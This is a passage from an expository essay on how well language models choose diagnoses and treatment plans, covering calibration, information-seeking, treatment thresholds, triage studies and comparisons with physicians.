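| Word problems, right attempts in the minority | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| Word problems, right attempts in the majority | 92.7% | 99.7% |

On Countdown, the checker solved most of the problem of right answers being rare. On the word problems, it found some of the rare right answers but rejected others that a vote would have kept, so overall it did only slightly better than voting. The checker probably helped more on Countdown because anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic, while checking a word problem means working out again what the question meant.

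Diagnosis looks more like the word problems, or worse. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* reports an attempt to rerank the ten diagnoses GPT-4 had listed for each case. The researchers gave a second model the case followed by the words "The final diagnosis is" and measured how strongly it predicted each listed disease as the next words. In the 340 cases where GPT-4's list contained the correct diagnosis, the second model ranked it first only 82 times (24%), while GPT-4's own order had it first 214 times (63%). The second model was tiny by current standards, and a good one might well improve on GPT-4. Its average performance looked fine, since the correct diagnosis beat the mean score of the wrong ones in 89% of cases. But to choose well, a model has to score the correct diagnosis above every wrong one, and a list of diagnoses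 usually includes at least one tempting wrong answer.

### When something outside the model can check

Choosing an answer is far easier when the candidates can be tested instead of judged by another model. Brown and colleagues gave a coding model real faults from software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, because the projects' own tests could identify a working repair among the failed attempts.

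Software tests are also sometimes wrong. Brown's team found that for 11.3% of the faults, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same repair. In a set of programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the contest listed as correct.

A proof checker is stricter. Lean, the best known, rejects any formal proof with a step that doesn't follow. In the formula above, $f$ is practically zero, so an accepted proof is right even if it was the only correct one in a million attempts.

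For example, in November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The theorem implies that, to answer a yes-or-no question about a body of data, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran the system on an unreleased Anthropic model, which reached the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had since read and understood it. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the conjecture as mathematicians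 understand it, but that takes much less work than checking the argument.

Nothing comparable exists for the decision to give the breathless woman an anticoagulant. If she takes it and recovers, she might have recovered anyway, and if she bleeds, the drug may still have been the right choice given what her doctor knew. Nobody can try both plans on her, compare the results and keep the better one. A clinical trial can show which option does better on average in patients like her, but it can't establish how much she fears a bleed or how long she will wait for the scanner.

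A diagnosis is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a treatment. A CT scan can usually show whether the patient has a clot, but it takes time, and someone has to choose which possibilities on the list are worth a scan.

### Stated confidence

When no outside check is available, a doctor could use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to doubt. This requires the confidence to be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

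The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $n$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 51 right (85%), and gives 40 at 70% confidence and gets 30 right (75%). Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by each group's share of the answers, is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$. Overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second both add to it.

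In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
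| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The two best models are off by about six percentage points, which is respectable. Error also varies by subject. The average across models was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident.

A calibration error of 0.10 doesn't mean that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, as Boie and colleagues say it does. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 80% confidence has an error of 0.10 because it is underconfident. A low error can also be misleading. If a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right nine times in ten, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't help a doctor tell which answers to check.

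*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tracks how confidence and diagnostic accuracy change as a model receives more information about a patient. The confidence that the model stated in words followed accuracy more consistently than estimates derived from word probabilities or from agreement between answers. There were exceptions with one of the two models, but stated confidence does seem to give some indication of whether a diagnosis is correct.

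All these tests assume that the right answer is among the options. A list of diagnoses may not include the right one, so whoever chooses from it must sometimes reject every entry. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 500 medical questions by replacing the correct option with one for insufficient information. The five models differed widely in how often they chose the new option, and some kept picking a wrong disease with high confidence. The test is slightly unfair because the case descriptions still contained enough information to work out the missing answer. In another part of the study, which kept the correct option, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and GPT-4o was overconfident.

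A single confidence figure also doesn't show how belief should be divided among the possible answers. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asks models to assign probabilities to the diseases in a differential diagnosis, and reports that several give substantial weight to clinically unacceptable diseases even when a plausible one is on the list. A good list with bad probabilities can still serve a doctor who considers every entry, but it is poor guidance for one who must stop at the first. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), the model with the most accurate probabilities was not the one that chose the best actions.

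A model can also remove expressions of doubt when someone asks it to tidy up a note. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) examined how three models handled 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The models often kept fewer than half of the original expressions of uncertainty. A summary can therefore present one diagnosis from a list of possibilities as settled, even though nobody decided on it.

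### How far a new fact should shift a judgement

Choosing well also means revising a judgement by the right amount when new information arrives. Medical schools have tested this for decades with script concordance tests. A question might describe the breathless woman, propose pulmonary embolism, and add that she had a hip operation three weeks ago. The candidate marks whether this makes embolism more likely, less likely or neither, and by how much. Examiners compare the candidate's answer with those of an expert panel, since there is no single correct answer.

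Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave 750 such questions to language models. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compares the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). In the version published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*), OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat the students on several exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

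The models typically shifted too far. They chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognise facts that should change nothing. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. Real patients mention many things that don't matter, but in most exam questions every detail has a purpose. A model that has learned from thousands of these questions may therefore treat every detail as important.

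PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may have made them less flexible, but the scores give this mixed support. The reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, while o3, another reasoning model, did better than both. All of these models are well behind current ones, and the test rewards agreement with experts, who can all be wrong. The result still matters for choosing a diagnosis. If an incidental fact sharply changes a model's estimates, the model may rank a diagnosis first because of the last detail someone typed.

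### Deciding to stop looking

In the studies so far, someone else chose which facts to give the model. A doctor also has to decide which facts to gather, and when to stop asking and commit to an answer. Premature closure means settling on an answer before gathering the needed information.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult simulated cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the first week in hospital and the long-term treatment plan. In each round, the model read a short description, then requested information one item at a time until it chose to give its diagnosis and treatment. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers validated its marking against an experienced haematologist's.

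Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where they made fewer than two requests on average. Several made one or two requests and then answered without obtaining the genetic results that determine the treatment.

One case illustrates the effect of stopping early. Most models began, correctly, with myelodysplastic syndrome, in which the bone marrow makes defective blood cells. By the last round the disease had turned into acute myeloid leukaemia, and the models typically identified that too. But 26 of the 29 that started with the right diagnosis lost marks at the end because they did not give the full subtype, which depends partly on abnormalities in the patient's chromosomes and carries a poor prognosis. "Acute myeloid leukaemia" was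 correct and sounded like a complete answer. Premature closure probably explains only part of this, because some models may have processed the chromosome results but failed to use them.

Models that obtained more of the information scored higher (a correlation of 0.69). But a strong model may both ask better questions and make better use of the answers, so the correlation doesn't prove that a weak model would improve if made to ask more questions.

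When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, its diagnosis in the last round was still not fully right 66% of the time. This varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors and Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14, so language models don't inevitably stick with their early errors.

Braitsch and colleagues list premature closure and anchoring (holding on to a first impression) among the dominant failures. The labels come from reading the models' written reasoning, and only 8.8% of the 1,008 passages they examined contained any labelled error. Either many failures did not appear in the written reasoning, or much of the loss in score had other causes, such as the greater precision required in the last round.

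The study also includes a result that seems to contradict the idea that models list possibilities well but decide badly. All 32 models scored lowest on differential reasoning (43.6% on average), below treatment (58.8%) and diagnosis (66.6%), roughly the order that Rao and colleagues found. However, when the researchers applied a standard rubric to the written reasoning of 17 models, the differential diagnosis earned 89% of the marks. Weighing rival diagnoses correctly is harder than naming them, and the two scores probably depend on these skills to different degrees.

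Models also ask too few questions outside blood cancer cases. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* includes 37 points where the right action was to ask for clarification before going further. GPT Sol recognised 10 of them, GPT Luna four and Gemini 2.5 Flash none.

INTERNIST-1 had an explicit rule for when to stop asking questions, but a language model has none unless somebody writes one. It stops when the words of a diagnosis become more probable than the words of another request for information. Braitsch and colleagues suspect that training mostly on complete cases encourages this, because those texts never show anyone gathering the facts.

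### The same case in different words

The choice can also depend on how someone tells the story. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 exam cases and had a language model retell each one in three voices, those of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who speaks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate program checked that each retelling kept every original fact. Twelve open models then chose from the same multiple-choice options.

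Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical version, 54.6% with the financial one and 53.1% with the cultural one. Models made 26% more errors with the two versions in patients' voices than with the clinical one. In one case, the clinical version described a man with dementia who had no hallucinations, and eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. In the cultural version, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The models apparently responded to the mention of the symptom even though the patient had denied it.

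Besides differing in tone, the retellings were over twice as long as the clinical version and often added a relevant detail, such as a home remedy. These additions don't seem to explain the accuracy gap, which was just as large for cases with few of them. In 84 cases the financial version happened to include the entire original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower. The models were small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Larger ones may be less affected, although size made no detectable difference within that range.

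Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the same model first rewrite the account as a clinical summary, and then answer from the summary alone, removed about half. However, the model sometimes invented plausible details when rewriting the account.

Shifts like these change a single answer more easily than a list. Suppose a model gives the breathless woman a 36% chance of embolism, 34% of pneumonia, 12% of heart failure, 8% of a COPD flare-up and 5% of asthma. She mentions that her grandson has had a cough, and the model moves three percentage points from embolism to pneumonia. The list still contains the same five diseases, but the single answer changes from embolism to pneumonia, which under the YEARS rule could be enough to cancel her scan. Embolism would drop off the list only if her remark cut its probability from 36% to below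 that of the sixth disease.

This fits the repeated runs by Bridges and colleagues, in which the correct diagnosis often changed rank but was in the top ten about as often each time. However, a stray remark can remove a disease that barely makes the list as easily as it can displace one that barely ranks first, and rare, dangerous diseases are often near the bottom. Singh and colleagues tested only single multiple-choice answers, so no one has yet measured how many of these diseases a patient's own wording would push off a list.

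## What a decision needs beyond a diagnosis

Suppose a model lists every possible cause of the woman's breathlessness with accurate probabilities: 36% for pulmonary embolism, 34% for pneumonia, and less for everything else. Her doctor still can't tell from the list whether to give her an anticoagulant. Embolism is the most likely cause, but she probably doesn't have one. The choice also depends on how much the drug would help her if she has a clot and how much it would harm her if she doesn't.

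### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treating is better than not treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let $B$ be how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and $H$ how much worse off a patient without the disease is with it. If the probability of disease is $p$, treating gains on average

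$$pB-(1-p)H,$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It applies when no further test is available.

*Dual processing model of medical decision-making* puts the risk of death for patients with an embolism at 25% without the anticoagulant heparin and between 2.5% and 7.5% with it, so heparin prevents about 20 deaths per 100 of these patients. Suppose heparin also causes a life-threatening bleed in 2 of every 100 people who take it, and such a bleed is as bad as a death. Bleeds then offset 2 of the 20 deaths prevented, so $B$ is 18. Patients without a clot face only the risk of a bleed, so $H$ is 2. The threshold is 2 ÷ (18 + 2), or 10%. The woman's probability of embolism is 36%, so the doctor should treat her even though she probably has something else.

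The threshold depends on the patient as well as the disease. If only 10% of patients like her would die untreated, and the drug prevented the same share of those deaths, the threshold would rise to 25%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger difference, which Boyles and others estimated from doctors' choices about invented patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For hospital patients, the threshold was 3.4% if they were unstable and 79.6% if they were stable. At a 50% chance of tuberculosis, these doctors would treat an unstable hospital patient but not a stable one.

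Doctors often disagree with the calculated thresholds for treatment. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations for tuberculosis of the lungs usually put the threshold at a 2% to 3% chance of disease, while most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. Doctors seem to consider a death caused by their treatment worse than one they fail to prevent. The calculations may also be too simple, because they leave out the strain on a clinic that treats everyone with a 3% chance of the disease. A language model's recommendation to treat also depends on some balance of benefit and harm, which the user can't check unless the output includes it.

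### Two diseases with different thresholds

A hypothetical man has a cough, weight loss and shadows on his chest X-ray. There is a 50% chance that he has sarcoidosis, an inflammation that often clears up on its own, and a 25% chance that he has tuberculosis. Doctors can treat sarcoidosis with months of steroids, which have serious side effects and can make an undetected infection worse. They treat tuberculosis with antibiotics. The benefits and harms below are made-up scores on a common scale.

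| | Sarcoidosis | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 25% |
| Benefit of treatment if he has the disease | 3 | 8 |
| Harm of treatment if he doesn't | 7 | 2 |
| Treatment threshold | 70% | 20% |
| Average gain from treating now | −2.0 | +0.5 |

If the doctor can't do any more tests, the man should start the antibiotics and not the steroids, even though sarcoidosis is twice as likely. A model that chose the treatment for the most likely diagnosis would wrongly recommend the steroids.

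Suppose the 25% is ten percentage points too high, and the true chance of tuberculosis is 15%. Treating it would then lose 0.5 points on average instead of gaining 0.5, so the right choice is not to treat it. The error would not affect top-1 or top-k accuracy, because sarcoidosis is still at the top of the list and tuberculosis is still on it. An error of ten percentage points in the probability of sarcoidosis would not have changed the right choice, since 60% is also below 70%. Errors of this size are plausible, since the stated confidence of the models Boie and colleagues tested was off by 6 to 13 percentage points on average.

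Close calls like this one are easy to get wrong, but they cost relatively little. If $t$ is the threshold, the average gain from treating equals

$$(B+H)(p-t),$$

so the loss from a wrong choice grows with the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Treating the man for tuberculosis at 15% loses half a point. Failing to treat him at 60% would lose four points, eight times as much. Simply counting a model's wrong decisions therefore gives a poor idea of the harm they do.

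The two thresholds also affect each other. Steroids are risky for the man partly because he may have tuberculosis. Once a doctor rules that out, steroids become safer and the threshold for treating sarcoidosis falls. De Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that extending the calculation to rival diagnoses is not trivial, and a patient like the breathless woman has at least five.

### When to test first

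Pauker and Kassirer added testing to the calculation in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should do nothing if the disease is unlikely enough, treat at once if it is likely enough, and test in between. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for the two limits that include the harm and cost of the test itself, here called $T$:

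$$p_{\text{test}}=\frac{(1-Sp)H+T}{(1-Sp)H+Se\,B},\qquad p_{\text{treat}}=\frac{Sp\,H-T}{Sp\,H+(1-Se)B}.$$

$Se$ is the test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and $Sp$ is its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative.

Suppose the man's hospital has a rapid tuberculosis test with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, both within the ranges that de Rooij and colleagues give for such tests. If the test is free and harmless, it is worth doing when the probability of tuberculosis is between about 1% and 62%. Above 62%, he should have the antibiotics without a test, because the probability would stay above the 20% treatment threshold even after a negative result. At 25%, he should have the test first. A positive result would raise the probability to 90% and a negative one would lower it to 5%, so he should be treated only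 if the result is positive.

He should also have the test if the true probability is 15%, so the ten-point error that reversed the treatment decision no longer matters. A model with mediocre probability estimates can therefore still give good advice where a good test is available. The test has to be safe as well as accurate. An equally accurate test that did one point of harm, as a biopsy might, would be worth doing only if the probability were between about 15% and 30%.

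These formulas treat a test result as either positive or negative. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests give a number, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is, so doctors who follow the classic formulas would test too little. The YEARS rule already varies its D-dimer cut-off in this way.

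### The facts a plan depends on

The doctor told the chatbot the woman's age, symptoms and pulse, but not what she fears, what other drugs she takes, or how long she must wait for a scan, any of which could change the plan.

Her preferences affect how much weight each harm should get. If she considers a bleed into the brain four times as bad as death, because she dreads living with the damage, the threshold for the anticoagulant rises from 10% to 40%. Her 36% chance of embolism is then too low to justify starting the drug before the scan. Other illnesses and drugs change the risks themselves. If an old stomach ulcer tripled her risk of a serious bleed, the threshold would be 30% even if she had no special dread of bleeding.

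Local resources determine which options exist. A plan to scan a patient within the hour is useless if the scanner is closed until morning. Timing matters too. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold for acting changes as a patient gets better or worse. A plan can therefore become wrong within hours, even if no one has learned anything new about the diagnosis.

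Waiting is much like a test, because the course of the illness provides information and the harm of the delay takes the place of $T$. It is often a good choice for sarcoidosis, which may clear up meanwhile, and a bad one for a large clot. Models may undervalue it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares how models and physicians judge whether patients can look after themselves, need a visit, or need tests or referrals. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, so current ones may be more restrained.

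| Input | Is it usually in the request? | Who could tell the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Rarely | The patient, once she understands the options |
| Other illnesses and drugs | Often, but incompletely | The patient, or her records |
| Local resources | Rarely | Hospital staff |
| Timing | Only up to the moment of asking | Staff, by reporting back later |
| Option to wait | Rarely | Staff who know whether anyone can recheck her |

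*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks what to take for a headache. The question is clear, but the safe answer may depend on facts that only the patient has, and even a larger model with more medical knowledge would have to ask for them.

Models often don't ask for missing information. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the shortened conversations to four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 answers. One thought the model had responded properly to the gap, by asking a question or expressing doubt, in 52% of them, and the other in 70%. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, but the figures were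 no better (46% and 68%) for the 28 answers where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information was missing.

Models can miss basic facts even when they can question the patient. In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models interview simulated patients based on the hospital records of 437 people. Depending on the model, 62% to 95% of the interviews omitted the patient's past medical history, which is where an old ulcer would appear. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, yet it omitted the history in 93% of its interviews. A limit on the number of questions may explain some of the omissions. But fuller conversations improved the models' diagnoses and did little to improve their treatment plans, so asking more questions may not be enough.

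A model also has to use what it learns. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two patient cases. Four models acknowledged the preference every time, but when they rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a five-point scale, the ratings shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Two cases is a very small sample, and a small shift may sometimes be right, since some treatments are worth having under almost any preferences. Still, a model's mention of the patient's wishes is poor evidence that they influenced its recommendation.

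### Plans with several defensible answers

Medical educators have built a theory around these differences. *Management Reasoning* (Cook, Durning and colleagues, 2019), like the work of Goh and colleagues, contrasts diagnosis, which usually has one right answer, with management, which typically has several reasonable ones. It adds that management involves negotiating the plan with the patient and adjusting it over time. A patient's wishes or a shortage of beds nearly always affects the plan but should not affect the diagnosis. A doctor can put off naming a disease, but CLOSLER's *Management Reasoning* points out that management often can't wait.

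Doctors sometimes disagree about a decision because they weigh the same facts differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians each chose between two medically reasonable options in 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Twelve language models each answered every dilemma ten times, and a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. It was no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians most.

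Like a model, a single doctor might give the same answer ten times, so consistency isn't a fault in itself. But different doctors have different priorities, while a hospital that relies on one model would apply that model's priorities to every patient. A user who sees the same answer every time may also assume it is the only reasonable one.

Chandak and colleagues deliberately chose cases that involved a conflict of values, so doctors probably disagree less often about ordinary plans. Doctors can also recognise a bad plan when there are several good ones. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who marked answers to a set of management cases agreed 95% of the time, more than on any of the other four tasks. They agreed on marks rather than on what they would have done themselves, but this still shows that a low score on a plan can reflect a real mistake.

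### The case for management being easier

Much everyday management follows guidelines and may be easier than diagnosis. A committee has already weighed benefit against harm for the typical patient, so the doctor only has to identify the condition and apply the recommendation. In MedBound Times, a physician who studies management reasoning acknowledges that, for clear-cut complaints, an AI diagnosis may be enough to get someone the right care. This would fit Rao and colleagues' finding that models did better on management than on differential diagnosis.

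Doctors handle much of this work by routine. *Management reasoning scripts* examines ten short videos of staged consultations. In most, the doctor moved quickly, and apparently automatically, to an obvious next step, such as starting a standard drug. A language model should be good at reproducing such sequences, since its training text contains many of them.

But the same videos include routines that went wrong. One doctor reflexively chose a common blood-pressure drug for a newly diagnosed patient. Another fluently explained the treatment, recommended a drug, listed its side effects and ended the visit without letting the patient speak. The researchers considered that consultation one of the least effective.

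Following a guideline also requires knowing which one applies. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) gives the example of converting a dose of methadone, an opioid, into the equivalent dose of morphine. The official American rule changed in 2023, so the same dose can have two correct conversions, depending on which version someone uses.

Routine management is easier mainly when someone has already established that the case is routine. Two patients with the same symptoms, pulse and probability of embolism may need different plans because one of them had a bleeding ulcer last year. If nobody mentions the ulcer and the model's output doesn't include a question about it, the model receives the same text for both patients and has no basis for recommending different plans.

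## Studies that test diagnosis and management together

A model that could ask about the ulcer might write a better plan. In several recent studies, models had to gather the facts themselves before giving a diagnosis and a plan, and researchers graded both for the same patients. Other studies gave models and doctors the same written cases.

### A simulated hospital stay

The widest gap in favour of diagnosis comes from *ClinEnv*, which recreates 3,509 real admissions to one American academic hospital. A program divides each admission into stages. Most stages end with a treatment decision that the hospital's doctors made, and the last one ends with the discharge diagnoses. The model starts with no clinical information, but it can question a simulated patient and nurse, request laboratory results and look up earlier admissions before it must submit its decisions.

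One patient had a month of chest pain, tiredness and anaemia. GPT-5.4 asked about her symptoms and requested a blood count. It also requested iron tests, but nobody had done them. It then chose an endoscopy to look for bleeding in her gut, as the hospital's doctors had. At the next stage, the model started an iron supplement, ferrous sulfate, while the doctors had started another, ferrous gluconate.

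| Score out of 1 | GPT-5.4 | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Stages with only diagnoses | 0.51 | 0.33–0.51 |
| Management stages | 0.17 | 0.09–0.17 |
| Procedures | 0.38 | 0.24–0.38 |
| Drugs | 0.10 | 0.07–0.10 |

Every model scored at least two and a half times as high on diagnosis as on management. Most of the shortfall in management comes from choosing medicines. GPT-5.4 scored nearly four times as high on choosing procedures as on choosing medicines.

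The marking accounts for part of this. ClinEnv uses concordance scoring, which treats whatever the hospital's doctors recorded as the right treatment. For a drug, the model first has to match the type of action (start, stop, switch or adjust), and a mismatch scores zero. If the action matches, the same drug scores 1, a close chemical relative 0.8, and a drug that only acts on the same body system 0.1. In one case, a patient was in severe pain from a growing cyst on the pancreas. The model and the doctors started different treatments, one choosing intravenous fluids and the other hydromorphone, a strong painkiller. The model scored zero, although such a patient could well need both.

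The scoring is more lenient for diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis earns partial credit if it falls in the right branch of the ICD tree, and by the last stage the model can ask about the whole hospital stay. The most common diagnoses in the answer key are chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, which the model can often find in the patient's history. The 0.51 for diagnosis therefore partly measures how well a model reads a record, and the 0.17 partly measures how well it guesses what one team prescribed.

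Still, the marking doesn't explain the whole gap. About 79% of the drug decisions were to start a drug, so a program that always answered "start" would have matched the type of action more often than any of the seven models, which matched it 53% to 73% of the time. Choosing a different but equally good drug can't explain the models' low scores on type of action.

Scores also fell as the admissions went on. GPT-5.4's score dropped from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. Before each new stage, the program tells the model what the hospital's doctors decided, so the model's own earlier mistakes did not cause the drop. The model went from asking about four questions per stage at the start to over 50 by the end, but the share of relevant facts it found stayed at about 45%. The ClinEnv team concludes that the models are limited by their reasoning, not by their access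 to information.

That conclusion seems premature. More than half of the relevant facts were still missing, including three quarters of the laboratory results. Later decisions may also be harder for anyone to predict. The woman with anaemia clearly needed someone to look for bleeding, but her doctors' last decision was to give her tramadol for rib pain. Another doctor could easily have chosen a different painkiller. ClinEnv has no physician baseline, so we don't know whether a second team of good doctors would score 0.2 or 0.8 on management. Testing doctors on the same stages would show how much of the fall is due to the models.

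### How urgently to seek care

Triage, deciding how soon a patient needs care, is a cleaner test of decisions because it has only a few possible answers. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it soon afterward. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes their study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

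AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a study that presented ChatGPT Health with 60 vignettes, each under 16 different conditions, for 960 replies in total. Three physicians independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. ChatGPT Health did well on the semi-urgent and urgent cases, but it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent.

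ChatGPT recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. It missed others, including diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood, and developing respiratory failure. In a respiratory case that DHInsights reports, the chatbot correctly described the danger but advised waiting. This is unusually direct evidence for the view that models are good at suggesting possibilities but bad at making decisions, because the chatbot did both in the same reply and got only the decision wrong.

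A simpler possible explanation for the overall pattern is that the program leans towards the middle of the scale. An emergency can only be rated too low and a non-urgent case only too high, so a program with this lean will make most of its errors at the two ends. One reviewer, in the study's *Peer Review File*, thought the lean probably reflected the mix of cases in the training data. Language models don't always lean this way, since in the script concordance tests they chose the ends of the scale too often.

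When a vignette played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, which would turn a 10% chance of such advice into a 57% chance. Race, gender and obstacles to getting care made no significant difference, although a study of this size could have missed small effects.

The 52% measures disagreement with three physicians who set the answers in advance, not how often an ordinary doctor or nurse would make the same mistakes after reading the same short text. The physician Sumant Ranji believes that clinicians are still better at real-world triage, which he calls the litmus test for diagnostic programs that patients use (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

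### The same test for models and doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the main evidence against the view. It compared OpenAI's o1 models from late 2024 with hundreds of physicians in six experiments, most of them on diagnosis.

The first used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of them, or 98% if very close or potentially helpful diagnoses also count. The model might have seen some of the solutions in training, but it did only slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%, compared with 79.8% on earlier cases), and the difference could be due to chance.

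For 136 of the puzzles, the researchers also asked the model which tests to order next. Two physicians judged the answer right in 87.5% of cases, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that a plan counted as helpful if it would have led to the diagnosis through a different test. Ordering tests is part of management, so these results are some evidence that the model could make decisions.

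The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, with the notes as staff had written them. The model o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine each gave up to five diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and they could rarely tell.

| List included the correct or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
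|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Because of the five-item limit, o1 could not outscore the physicians by writing longer lists. Its lead over them was largest on arrival, when the least information was available. o1 scored 14.5 percentage points lower on arrival than on admission, which is consistent with Rao's view that models struggle when information is scarce, but the physicians' scores dropped more, by 23.6 and 19.7 points.

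This is good evidence of how well the model can list possible diagnoses, but little evidence of how well it makes decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that described the task as emergency room decisions, when the model had only given second opinions on the diagnosis. Brodeur and his co-authors acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly have to decide which patients need care first, where to send them and what to do immediately.

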